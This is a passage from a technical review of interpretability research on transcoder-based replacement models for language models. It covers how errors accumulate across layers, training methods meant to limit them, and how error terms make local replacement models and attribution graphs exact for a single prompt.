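Some published figures are far higher than 50%. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied how Qwen3 models store, update and retrieve facts about a user. They used public per-layer transcoders that cover every MLP layer and compared each replacement model with its original:

| Model | Layers | Transcoder variant | Same top token | KL divergence |
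|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | Sparser | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | Standard | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Standard | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | Sparser | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

The term "replacement model" doesn't show whether these models ran on transcoders alone. If they did, the errors of up to 40 layers would have almost no effect. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses the dictionaries' outputs as they are, from a local one, which corrects them with the reconstruction error to preserve the original MLP outputs. Other work uses the term less strictly. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to a network of transcoders whose reconstruction residuals the paper also tracks.

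Mao and colleagues don't specify which kind of model they used for the table. They define a local model for tracing circuits, which includes error terms and keeps attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen. Such a model matches the original exactly, apart from rounding, on the prompt it was built for, no matter how bad its dictionaries are.

The results also suggest that error terms were present. The sparser transcoders score at least as well as the standard ones, although sparser dictionaries normally reconstruct less accurately. The divergences are also about the size that rounding could produce. The experiments ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the model's output scores fall in that range, rounding can cause a divergence of around 0.001 between two mathematically identical runs. The test had 150 prompts per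 model, so 98.7% agreement means two disagreements and 97.3% means four. Rounding could cause that many by changing the top prediction on a few prompts where the highest scores were nearly tied.

None of this is proof, but it affects an argument in the paper. In the 0.6B model, Mao and colleagues found no sign of the circuits that extract facts and ground answers in them. They take the 98.7% agreement as evidence that poor transcoders aren't the reason. If error terms supplied whatever the transcoders missed, the agreement isn't evidence of how good the transcoders are, and poor transcoders could still be the reason.

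Even without error terms, the figure would not be comparable with the 18-layer model's 50%. All the prompts came from three fixed templates, and each ended with the beginning of a structured answer, so the next token had to be a specific kind of content. In one template, the model only chooses among four commands (add, update, delete or none). Such a prompt narrows the choice much more than a random passage does, and this test didn't filter out confident predictions as the 18-layer test did.

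### Scores from attribution graphs

Some figures do not measure output. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) published software for training CLTs in *CLT-Forge* and used it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama CLT has 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, about a million in total, and was trained on 300 million tokens. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has ten times as many features and was trained on roughly ten times as much data.

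Draye and colleagues report that the CLTs for both models explain about 70 to 80% of the variance, with a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. The two scores roughly measure how much of the influence in an attribution graph comes from features instead of error nodes. The graphs use frozen attention patterns, and the error nodes keep the output exact, so a replacement score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model would predict the same token in 80% of cases without the error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which compares ways of distributing active features among layers, also uses these scores, averaged over 100 prompts.

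If the explained variance was normalized in the usual way, it corresponds to an error of 20 to 30%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku in earlier work. These are all local errors, and the comparison is rough because the models, data and number of active features differ.

The conditions behind the four sets of figures are easiest to compare side by side:

| Source | Error terms | Attention | Test inputs | Result |
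|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | None | Running | Text tokens predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | About 50% same top token |
| Mazur and colleagues | None | Running | 512 image prompts | Latent cosine of 0.78 |
| Mao and colleagues | Unspecified, probably present | Unspecified, probably frozen | 150 templated prompts per model | 97.3–98.7% same top token |
| Draye and colleagues | Present | Frozen | Unspecified | Graph scores of 0.8 and 0.95 |

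Only the first two rows clearly describe dictionaries running on their own, and they give different measures for different kinds of model. The 50% is therefore the only clear result for a language model, and it can be compared only with results for the other replacements in the same experiment: smaller CLTs, per-layer transcoders, and the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero.

### Replacing attention as well

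All these models keep their original attention layers, which respond to errors in the residual stream unless a researcher freezes the attention patterns. The response can be abrupt because attention weights depend exponentially on scores. If two earlier positions have scores of 5 and 4, attention takes 73% from the first and 27% from the second. An error that lowers the first score by 1 makes the shares equal, and one that lowers it by 2 reverses them. The layer then takes most of its information from the wrong position, even though its parameters are unchanged. Freezing the patterns hides this effect, so a replacement model with frozen patterns should agree with the original more often than one that computes its own.

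Some researchers also replace the attention layers, mainly because frozen attention patterns can't explain why a model attends where it does. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a dictionary that breaks an attention layer into small, sparsely active heads. Together with transcoders, it turned a two-layer transformer into a fully sparse replacement model. The resulting graph contained the induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. The model was too limited for more interesting behavior. Finding one circuit also doesn't show how often the replacement model's outputs agree with the original's.

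The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since extended the approach to Qwen3-1.7B. The team calls these models complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a web tool for such graphs, uses the same name and shows the attention units as nodes next to the transcoder features. No figure seems to be available for these models' output agreement without error terms.

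Such a figure would be especially informative because replacing attention roughly doubles the number of successive approximations. In the simple calculation above, 17 replaced layers that each preserve the top token 96% of the time give 50% agreement. Replacing the 18 attention layers too, at the same 96% rate, would lower agreement to 24%. A complete replacement model also has no original layers left to correct errors in the residual stream, so the damping that researchers have measured in trained transformers would have to come from the dictionaries.

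### What the error at each layer predicts

Among dictionaries of the same type, those with lower error at each layer seem to produce better replacement models. As the CLTs for the 18-layer model grew, their reconstruction error fell while the number of active features stayed roughly constant, and the replacement model's agreement with the original rose. The error at each layer is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between two sizes of the same design.

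Reconstruction error is a poor guide to KL divergence when comparing different designs of replacement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built replacements from the model's own neurons by keeping only the most active ones and, in most variants, adding a small trained correction. Transcoders had a reconstruction error between those of two corrected variants, but their KL divergence was substantially higher than that of any neuron-based replacement. The errors of the neuron-based replacements may lie in directions to which the model is less sensitive. The neurons they keep also retain their original weights, so they may respond to a disturbed input more like the original MLP, which would matter most when many layers are replaced.

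Ameisen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their measurements, both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability. The two results are hard to compare, though, because Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a fixed threshold to zero and added no correction, while *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept a fixed number of the most active neurons and usually added a trained correction.

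The error at each layer also doesn't determine the size of the total error. Take 17 MLP outputs of equal length at right angles to each other, each with an error 34% as long as the output, as in the 18-layer model. If the errors are also at right angles to each other, the sum of the outputs is off by 34%. If all the errors point the same way, it is off by 140%. The average squared error at each layer is 11.5% in both cases, and neither case includes the effect of one dictionary's errors on the outputs of the others.

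One could distinguish these cases by replacing first one layer, then two, and so on, and recording the KL divergence each time. Nobody seems to have published such a curve for transcoders. For small errors, the divergence is approximately proportional to the square of the error's length. Suppose that replacing any single layer causes a divergence of 0.02 and later layers pass the errors on unchanged. With unrelated errors, the divergence would grow in proportion to the number of replaced layers and reach 0.34 after 17. With aligned errors, it would grow with the square of that number and reach 5.8, although the approximation would fail long before that. If plateaus protect the model, the divergence should stay low for the first few replacements and then rise suddenly. Since layers differ, the order of replacement would affect the result, so for a fair comparison one would have to average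 over many orders.

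## Training dictionaries to limit accumulated error

Researchers usually train each transcoder separately to imitate one MLP layer on inputs from the original model, then combine the transcoders into a replacement model. The residual streams in the replacement model differ from those used in training, so part of the accumulated error comes from the training method. Several groups have therefore tried other loss functions, other training inputs, and features that write to more than one layer.

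### What a layer-by-layer loss leaves out

The standard transcoder loss, in the form that Dunefsky and colleagues use, adds a sparsity penalty to the squared local error $\|e_k\|^2$ of a single layer $k$. But the error that reaches the end of the model is, for small errors,

$$d_L \approx \sum_k M_k e_k, \qquad \|d_L\|^2 \approx \sum_k \|M_k e_k\|^2 + 2\sum_{j<k}\langle M_j e_j,\; M_k e_k\rangle$$

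where $M_k$ is the product of the factors $I + \hat{J}$ of all layers after $k$. The layer-by-layer loss treats every direction of $e_k$ alike, although later layers enlarge some directions and shrink others. It contains no cross terms, so it is the same whether the errors of two layers reinforce or cancel each other. It also puts no direct constraint on the Jacobians inside $M_k$, because it only compares outputs on clean input.

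For example, suppose that two dictionaries make errors along the same direction and that later layers pass them on unchanged. Layer-by-layer training favors errors of 1 and 1 over errors of 1.2 and −1.2, because their squares sum to 2 rather than 2.88. Training on the model's output favors the second pair, because those errors cancel while the first pair adds up to 2. The output is then exact, but each dictionary describes its own MLP layer less accurately.

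### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the squared error with a comparison of predictions. They put an SAE into a frozen model, let the remaining layers run on its reconstruction, and minimized

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

Here $y$ is the original model's output distribution, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the SAE in place, $z$ is the feature activations and $\phi$ is the sparsity coefficient. This loss has no term that rewards the reconstruction for resembling the activation. Braun and colleagues argue that an SAE trained on squared error wastes features on patterns that make up much of the activation but hardly affect the prediction. The KL term penalizes an error only to the extent that it changes the output.

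They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The third adds a term that is explained below the table.

| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With equal numbers of active features, both kinds of output-trained SAE increased the loss less than 45% as much as the squared-error SAEs did. A larger dictionary or twice as much training data did not noticeably help the squared-error SAEs. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, because every step runs the rest of the model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes a version that needs less compute because it adds the KL term only in a short fine-tuning phase at the end.

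The SAE trained on KL divergence alone had a serious flaw. The activations at every later layer were much farther from the original ones than with the squared-error SAE, although the predictions were equally good. The rest of the model had evidently reached similar predictions by a different route. Braun and colleagues had anticipated this and tested a loss with an additional term,

$$\frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\big\|_2^2$$

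which penalizes differences between the two models' activations at the layers after the SAE. In later layers this brought the activations about as close to the original as the squared-error SAE did, and it kept most of the gain in sparsity. At layer 6 itself the reconstruction remained worse, as one would expect from a loss without a term for that layer.

All these tests used one SAE in an otherwise intact model. The layers after it kept their original weights, so no other dictionary could learn to cancel its errors. When researchers train a stack of dictionaries together, one dictionary can learn to cancel another's errors.

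### When training and testing use different inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues examined such stacks in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for all four MLP layers, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer and the KL divergence of the output as the loss. They trained some on clean inputs and others on inputs that carried the errors of earlier transcoders. They also trained a set of per-layer transcoders one layer at a time, with the other three MLPs intact. They then tested the transcoders under all three protocols. The table shows how much the per-layer transcoders increased cross-entropy loss over the original model's 2.71.

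| Training mode | Tested in the same mode | Tested in another mode |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four together) |
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean-input) |

An increase of 0.18 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 16%, and an increase of 3 lowers it by 95%. The same transcoders can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the test. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Overall, the mismatched results were 3 to 20 times as bad as the matched ones.

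Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the jointly trained transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors. Suppose the layer-1 transcoder writes 3 units too much along some direction. If its errors propagate during training, the layer-2 transcoder can learn to detect the surplus in its input and write −3. On clean input there is no surplus to detect, so it writes no correction and the 3 units reach the output. If training uses clean input instead, the layer-2 transcoder never receives the surplus, but it can learn to predict it because the layer-1 error depends on the same text. Its correction may then fail in a test where errors propagate, because its input is unlike any in its training.

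The single-layer transcoders help show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar inputs. They weren't trained on altered inputs either, but each was trained separately, so none could learn to cancel another's errors. All four together raised the loss by less than 1, compared with about 3 for the jointly trained clean-input ones. Unfamiliar inputs alone therefore explain perhaps a third of the damage. Most of the rest probably comes from joint training on the output, which tolerates a large error in one dictionary as long as the others cancel it.

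A later dictionary can reduce an earlier error and still be faithful to the original model. Trained transformers damp many disturbances, and a transcoder that responded to altered inputs as its MLP does would damp them too. A replacement is unfaithful when it makes a correction that the original MLP would not make.

In a model with only four layers, an error passes through at most three other transcoders. A deeper model has more errors and more dictionaries that could cancel them, but whether this would widen the gap is unknown. The result also concerns transcoders trained on the model's output. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues were trained to match each MLP output on clean input, which encourages them much less to cancel errors across layers. Their weakness is that nothing in training prepares them for their own errors.

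### Decomposing the weights instead

The method that Bushnaq and colleagues propose, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), avoids substitute functions altogether. It splits every weight matrix in the attention and MLP layers into many simple pieces and a remainder:

$$W_l = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta_l$$

For each token, an auxiliary network estimates each piece's importance $g_c$, between 0 and 1. Training then scales each piece by a factor $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and minimizes the KL divergence between the original output and the output with the altered weights. A piece with importance 1 stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 may be kept, weakened or removed. Other loss terms keep the number of important pieces small.

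Training draws some of these factors at random and chooses others by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. This is meant to rule out hidden cancellation. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. VPD must therefore count both as important, whereas a method that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once could miss them.

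VPD's pieces add up to the original weights and keep the original nonlinearities, so a reduced model performs part of the MLP's own computation. Training also exposes the reduced model to many combinations of intact and reduced layers. In the comparison with transcoders, VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. The best transcoders raised it less in the mode they had trained for, for example by 0.23 with 16 active features per layer on clean input.

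VPD is less robust than these figures suggest. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful permitted factors, the KL divergence reached 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal, although they doubt that complete robustness to such a search would be desirable. VPD also lacks the main convenience of transcoders. It keeps the MLP nonlinearities, so no fixed linear weights connect the pieces on either side of them, and Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to trace these connections.

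### Switching between the original and the replacement

Another remedy is to train on mixtures of original and replaced layers. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did this in a 28-layer model. They wanted to know what fine-tuning had changed between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained to write out long chains of reasoning. At each layer they took the MLP of the first model (the base) and trained a transcoder $T$ to supply what was missing:

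$$\mathrm{MLP}_{base}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{target}(x)$$

Everything else in the replacement model, including attention, comes from the reasoning model. The loss adds a sparsity penalty to the KL divergence of the output, the normalized squared error of the residual stream at every layer, and two bridging losses:

$$\mathcal{L}^{r \to t} = \sum_{l} \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\; M^{L} \circ \cdots \circ M^{l+1}(\hat{h}_l)\big)$$

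$$\mathcal{L}^{t \to r} = \sum_{l} \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\; \hat{M}^{L} \circ \cdots \circ \hat{M}^{l+1}(h_l)\big)$$

Here $M^l$ is layer $l$ of the target model, $\hat{M}^l$ is its replacement, and $h_l$ and $\hat{h}_l$ are the two models' residual streams after layer $l$. The first loss feeds the replacement's stream into the original layers, which can't have learned to correct its errors. The second feeds the original stream into the replaced layers, which must then work without the errors they might otherwise have adapted to. With 28 layers, there are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, ways to combine original and replaced layers. The bridging losses cover only the combinations that switch once between the two models, and each training step samples one switching point to save compute.

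To test the result, Hu and colleagues replaced only the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ layers or a single layer with adapters. The KL divergence was always lower than with all layers replaced, and it fell steadily as more original layers were restored. They take this as evidence that each adapter approximates its own layer and doesn't rely on later adapters to correct its errors. If later adapters had been correcting earlier errors, restoring the original layers in their place could have made the output worse.

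The bridging losses train the model for the first two kinds of replacement, so success on those partly reflects training. Replacing a single middle layer requires two switches, which training didn't include, so success there is better evidence. None of these tests covers scattered subsets, such as every other layer.

Hu and colleagues also trained an adapter without the bridging losses. Its squared error in the residual stream stayed very low, but the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially, most of all when adapters replaced the last $k$ layers. In that test the replaced layers receive a clean stream, like the error-propagating transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues tested on clean input. So a small squared error at every layer didn't guarantee that the replaced layers worked with the original ones.

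The finished adapters agreed with the reasoning model on the most likely token in 86% to 91% of cases, with an average of only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer and token. These figures aren't comparable to the 50% agreement of the 18-layer replacement model, because an adapter has a much easier task. It models only the difference between two versions of a network, and the frozen base MLP computes the rest. Without adapters, the base MLPs combined with the reasoning model's other weights already agreed in 71.5% of cases. Fine-tuning the base MLPs directly raised this to 91.5%, so the denser adapters came close to the best result one could expect from the training data. The base MLPs may also damp disturbances much as the target's MLPs do, whereas a full transcoder would have to learn to do so.

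Text generation is a harder test because each wrong token becomes part of the next input. On four reasoning benchmarks, with answers thousands of tokens long, the adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. But 12% of the answers from the sparsest adapters ended in repetitive text that Hu and colleagues had to cut off, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model.

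### Shortening the chain

The architecture of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) limits accumulated error because its early features write directly to later layers, and errors made in between don't affect those contributions. In the extreme case, all features would be in the first layer, and no encoder would read a residual stream altered by earlier errors.

This advantage comes with an incentive to leave out intermediate steps. Suppose the original model computes $p$ at layer 1 and uses it at layer 2 to compute $q$. A faithful description needs two active features. If $q$ can also be predicted directly from the input of layer 1, a single feature can write $p$ to layer 1 and $q$ to layer 2, and the sparsity penalty favors this solution. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy model that computes Boolean functions, where the true circuits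 are known. The CLT rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behavior but hid how the model produced it.

Researchers can also reduce the errors of a CLT by distributing its active features better. The usual TopK method keeps the same number of features at every layer, although some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. *Cross-Layer TopK* gives all layers one shared budget. For each token it ranks the features of the whole model by

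$$s_i^l = \max(z_i^l, 0)\cdot\big\|\big[w_i^{l \to l};\, \ldots;\, w_i^{l \to L}\big]\big\|_2$$

where $z_i^l$ is the value of feature $i$ at layer $l$ before selection and the norm covers all its decoder vectors, and then keeps the $K$ highest. The score is thus the size of everything the feature would write. The loss remains the sum of squared errors over all layers, plus a small term that revives unused features.

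In Qwen3-8B-Base, with 36 layers and 360 active features per token, this lowered the average unexplained variance from 27.6% to 27.1%. Unexplained variance fell more in layers 15 to 19, by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points from above 40%. It rose in the last nine layers, which lost most of their features. In attribution graphs, the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617. JumpReLU was worse on both measures, even though it used 452 features per token.

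These modest gains don't show that accumulated error fell, because both measures rely on the original model's activations or on error terms. The trade between middle and late layers could even increase accumulated error, because the method scales every layer's MLP output to the same typical size before measuring error. If late MLPs write larger vectors, as in many models whose stream grows with depth, the same relative error is larger in absolute terms there, and few layers remain that could damp it. Testing the output while letting errors propagate through the layers would show whether accumulated error fell.

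The distribution of features also fits the concern about shortcuts. Layer 3 is easy to reconstruct but had 13.8 active features per token, nearly as many as the hardest layers, while the last layer had 0.9. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes this to how easily early features can write to all later layers. The last MLP's output therefore comes largely from features that read the residual stream at much earlier layers.

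Enlarging the dictionary reduces the error slowly. In these experiments, doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by 9%. If the trend for total features continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

### Correct output from the wrong mechanism

Braun and colleagues defend end-to-end training by arguing that a good explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to train for performance directly. This argument is convincing for a single dictionary whose effect on later activations is also controlled, but much less so for a whole stack trained only on the output, as the mismatch experiment shows.

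Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by different steps. If two algorithms had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. Layer-by-layer training imposes a similar condition, since each transcoder has to match the original model after a single step. Training on the output alone removes this condition. The bridging losses and the loss term for later activations partly restore it, so they are preferable to pure KL training for tracing circuits.

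Output training also leaves more freedom in the choice of features. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders from different random starting points, matched each feature to the most similar one in the other run, and averaged the cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 with the squared-error loss but only 0.44 with the KL loss, and CLTs scored 0.61 and 0.35. VPD's vectors scored only about 0.5. Many different sets of features can produce similar outputs, which counts against reading any one set as the model's own. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have several equally faithful decompositions.

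Agreement on unfamiliar inputs would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, but it still wouldn't prove one. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the work on unfaithful CLTs noted that two different circuits could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly.

### Matching the MLP's response

Layer-by-layer training doesn't guarantee the right mechanism either. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate, which two ReLU features per coordinate can do exactly:

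$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these features. Olah then used training data in which about 5% of the points were copies of a single point $p$, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. Because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognizes $p$ and writes $p$, a mechanism the original layer does not have.

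The error is in the derivative. A feature that writes $p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$ gives the correct output (1, 1, 1) at $x = p$. But if the first coordinate of $x$ drops to 0.9, the real layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), while the feature writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), spreading the change to the other two coordinates.

Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\|J_{MLP} - J_{TC}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\big\|J_{MLP}\,v - J_{TC}\,v\big\|_2^2$$

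The equation holds for random vectors $v$ whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Other random vectors may require a constant factor. The equation makes the penalty practical to compute, because training can compare the responses to a few random disturbances instead of computing both matrices in full. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorized feature, but the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

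Penalizing the mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's is, in principle, the most direct remedy for accumulated error. If the two matched, the replacement model would amplify and damp small errors as the original does. But Olah presents the result as preliminary and notes that a transcoder can match the slopes using features that have large weights but are barely active, which satisfies the penalty without reproducing the mechanism. He adds that an exact match may be undesirable, because under superposition part of the MLP's Jacobian probably reflects interference between features. The penalty also does not account for larger errors that push a JumpReLU feature across its threshold.

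*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how well transcoders trained without such a penalty match the MLP's Jacobian. It compared six public transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to replacements made of the MLP's own most active neurons. In late layers, the cosine similarity with the MLP's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the transcoders than for the neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' agreement came from features that closely resemble single neurons. The remaining features contributed about 0.1 to the cosine similarity in most layers.

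However it is trained, a sparse transcoder with $k$ active features has a Jacobian of rank at most $k$, so it can respond to disturbances in at most $k$ independent directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that even the best possible approximation improved only a little on the neurons. A Jacobian penalty might therefore close most of the gap between transcoders and neurons, but it couldn't make a very sparse transcoder respond like the full MLP.

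Nobody seems to have trained transcoders for every layer of a language model with this penalty and then run them together. A related option would be to feed each transcoder the altered stream and train it to match what the original MLP would write for that same altered input:

$$\big\|\mathrm{MLP}_l(\hat{x}_l) - \mathrm{TC}_l(\hat{x}_l)\big\|_2^2$$

with $\hat{x}_l$ for the MLP input in the replacement model. The transcoder would meet realistic errors in training, including large ones, but the loss would penalize any correction that the MLP itself doesn't make.

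## Error terms and the local replacement model

None of these training methods removes the error entirely. To trace one answer, a researcher needs a model that gives that answer, but a replacement model that runs on dictionaries alone often gives a different one. Researchers usually correct this by calculating each dictionary's error on that prompt and adding it back as a constant.

### Error terms in sparse feature circuits

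Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such constants with SAEs in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of the six-layer model Pythia-70M, and wrote each activation as its reconstruction plus an error term, $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$. The error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. They treated every feature and every error at every token position as a node in the model's computation, used gradients to estimate each node's effect on the output, and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold.

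This only works if the software treats the error as a constant. If it recalculated $\varepsilon$ as $x$ minus the reconstruction whenever a feature changed, the error would cancel the change in the reconstruction, and every feature would appear to have no effect. Marks and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant when computing derivatives.

They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, for example on whether the model prefers "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". To evaluate a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculated

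$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb form, $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with all nodes set to their averages. They started at layer 2, because earlier components mostly respond to specific words, which differed between the prompts used to find the circuit and those used to test it. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half.

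The comparison isn't quite fair, because an error node is an entire vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful even large circuits could be. Removing the ones on the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. *RelP* (2025) repeated the test with a different attribution method and found the same pattern.

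This is probably because only the residual-stream SAEs replace the whole stream. Transcoders and the SAEs on attention and MLP outputs can lose only part of what one layer adds to it.

Marks and colleagues also found that switching off a few features eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all error nodes left in place. This suggests that the error nodes supply much of what the model needs to function at all, but that task-specific information passes mainly through features.

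### Building an exact copy for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues apply the same idea to transcoders. Their local replacement model takes four steps to build:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record all attention patterns, all normalization denominators, and the output $y_c^l$ of the MLP at each layer $l$ and position $c$.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values.
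3. Put the dictionaries in place of the MLP layers and calculate their outputs $\hat{y}_c^l$ on the recorded inputs.
4. At every layer and position, add the constant vector $\varepsilon_c^l = y_c^l - \hat{y}_c^l$.

If an MLP wrote (3, 1) at some position and its dictionary wrote (2.4, 1.1), the error term there is (0.6, −0.1).

On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same residual stream as the original at every layer. The proof is by induction. Both models start from the same token embeddings. Suppose that their streams are identical up to layer $l$. The frozen attention patterns and denominators have the values that the original model computes on this prompt, so the attention layer adds the same vector in both models, and the MLP and the dictionary receive the same input. The dictionary's features then have the same activations as in step 3, and its output is $\hat{y}_c^l$.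 In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) this output also depends on features at earlier layers, but these too have their recorded activations. Adding the error term gives

$$\hat{y}_c^l + \varepsilon_c^l = \hat{y}_c^l + (y_c^l - \hat{y}_c^l) = y_c^l$$

so both streams enter layer $l+1$ with the same values. Repeating this up to the last layer shows that the outputs are identical too.

The error term $\varepsilon^l$ is the negative of the local error $e_l$ in the error recursion. It cancels each new error at the layer where it arises, so the accumulated error $d_l$ stays at zero and every dictionary receives an unaltered input.

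The proof doesn't need frozen attention patterns, because the attention layers would compute the same patterns from identical streams. The patterns are frozen to make the connections between features linear. The proof also doesn't require good dictionaries. Even a dictionary that always outputs zero gives a perfect match, because the error terms then contain the complete MLP outputs.

An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank claims about features by strength. For the strongest, such as the claim that a feature explains part of the network's computation, they require intervening on the feature and measuring what changes. The local replacement model is guaranteed by construction to match the original only when there is no intervention.

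### How one node contributes to another

The attribution graph of a prompt has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. For a source feature $s$ at layer $l_s$ and position $c_s$ and a target feature $t$ at layer $l_t$ and position $c_t$, the edge weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{l = l_s}^{l_t - 1} \big(W_{dec,\,s}^{\,l_s \to l}\big)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\,l \,\to\, c_t,\,l_t}\; W_{enc,\,t}^{\,l_t}$$

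Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, the $W_{dec,\,s}$ are the vectors it writes to successive MLP outputs, and $W_{enc,\,t}$ is the target's encoder vector. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the Jacobian of the original model's residual stream from where the source writes to where the target reads, with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators.

This Jacobian is a sum over all routes from source to target. Each step of a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix. The stop-gradients exclude routes through other MLP layers, which appear in the graph as paths with several edges through the features of those layers.

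Suppose that a feature with activation 5 writes to layers 3 and 4, that the target is at layer 5 of the same position, and that the products of decoder vector, Jacobian and encoder vector are 0.3 and 0.1. The edge weight is then 5 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 2. For an error node or a token embedding, the vector itself takes the place of the activation and decoder vectors:

$$w_{\varepsilon \to t} = \varepsilon^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}\, W_{enc,\,t}$$

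Since all these connections are linear, the stream that the target feature reads is a sum of contributions from the embeddings, the earlier features and the error terms. The feature's preactivation $h_t$, its value before the activation function, is the dot product of this stream with the encoder vector. It therefore equals the sum of the incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s w_{s \to t}$$

Bias terms in the model or dictionaries add another constant. In their version for image models, Mazur and colleagues combine the biases, the constant part of the frozen attention, and the cached attention reconstruction terms into one number per target feature, which they leave out of the graph.

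Finding the edges takes one backward pass for each target, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) limits a graph to 7,500 features by default and starts from at most ten likely next tokens. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the direct effects are exact, given the attention patterns and denominators. The node effects in sparse feature circuits are only estimates, because their gradients pass through the model's nonlinear layers.

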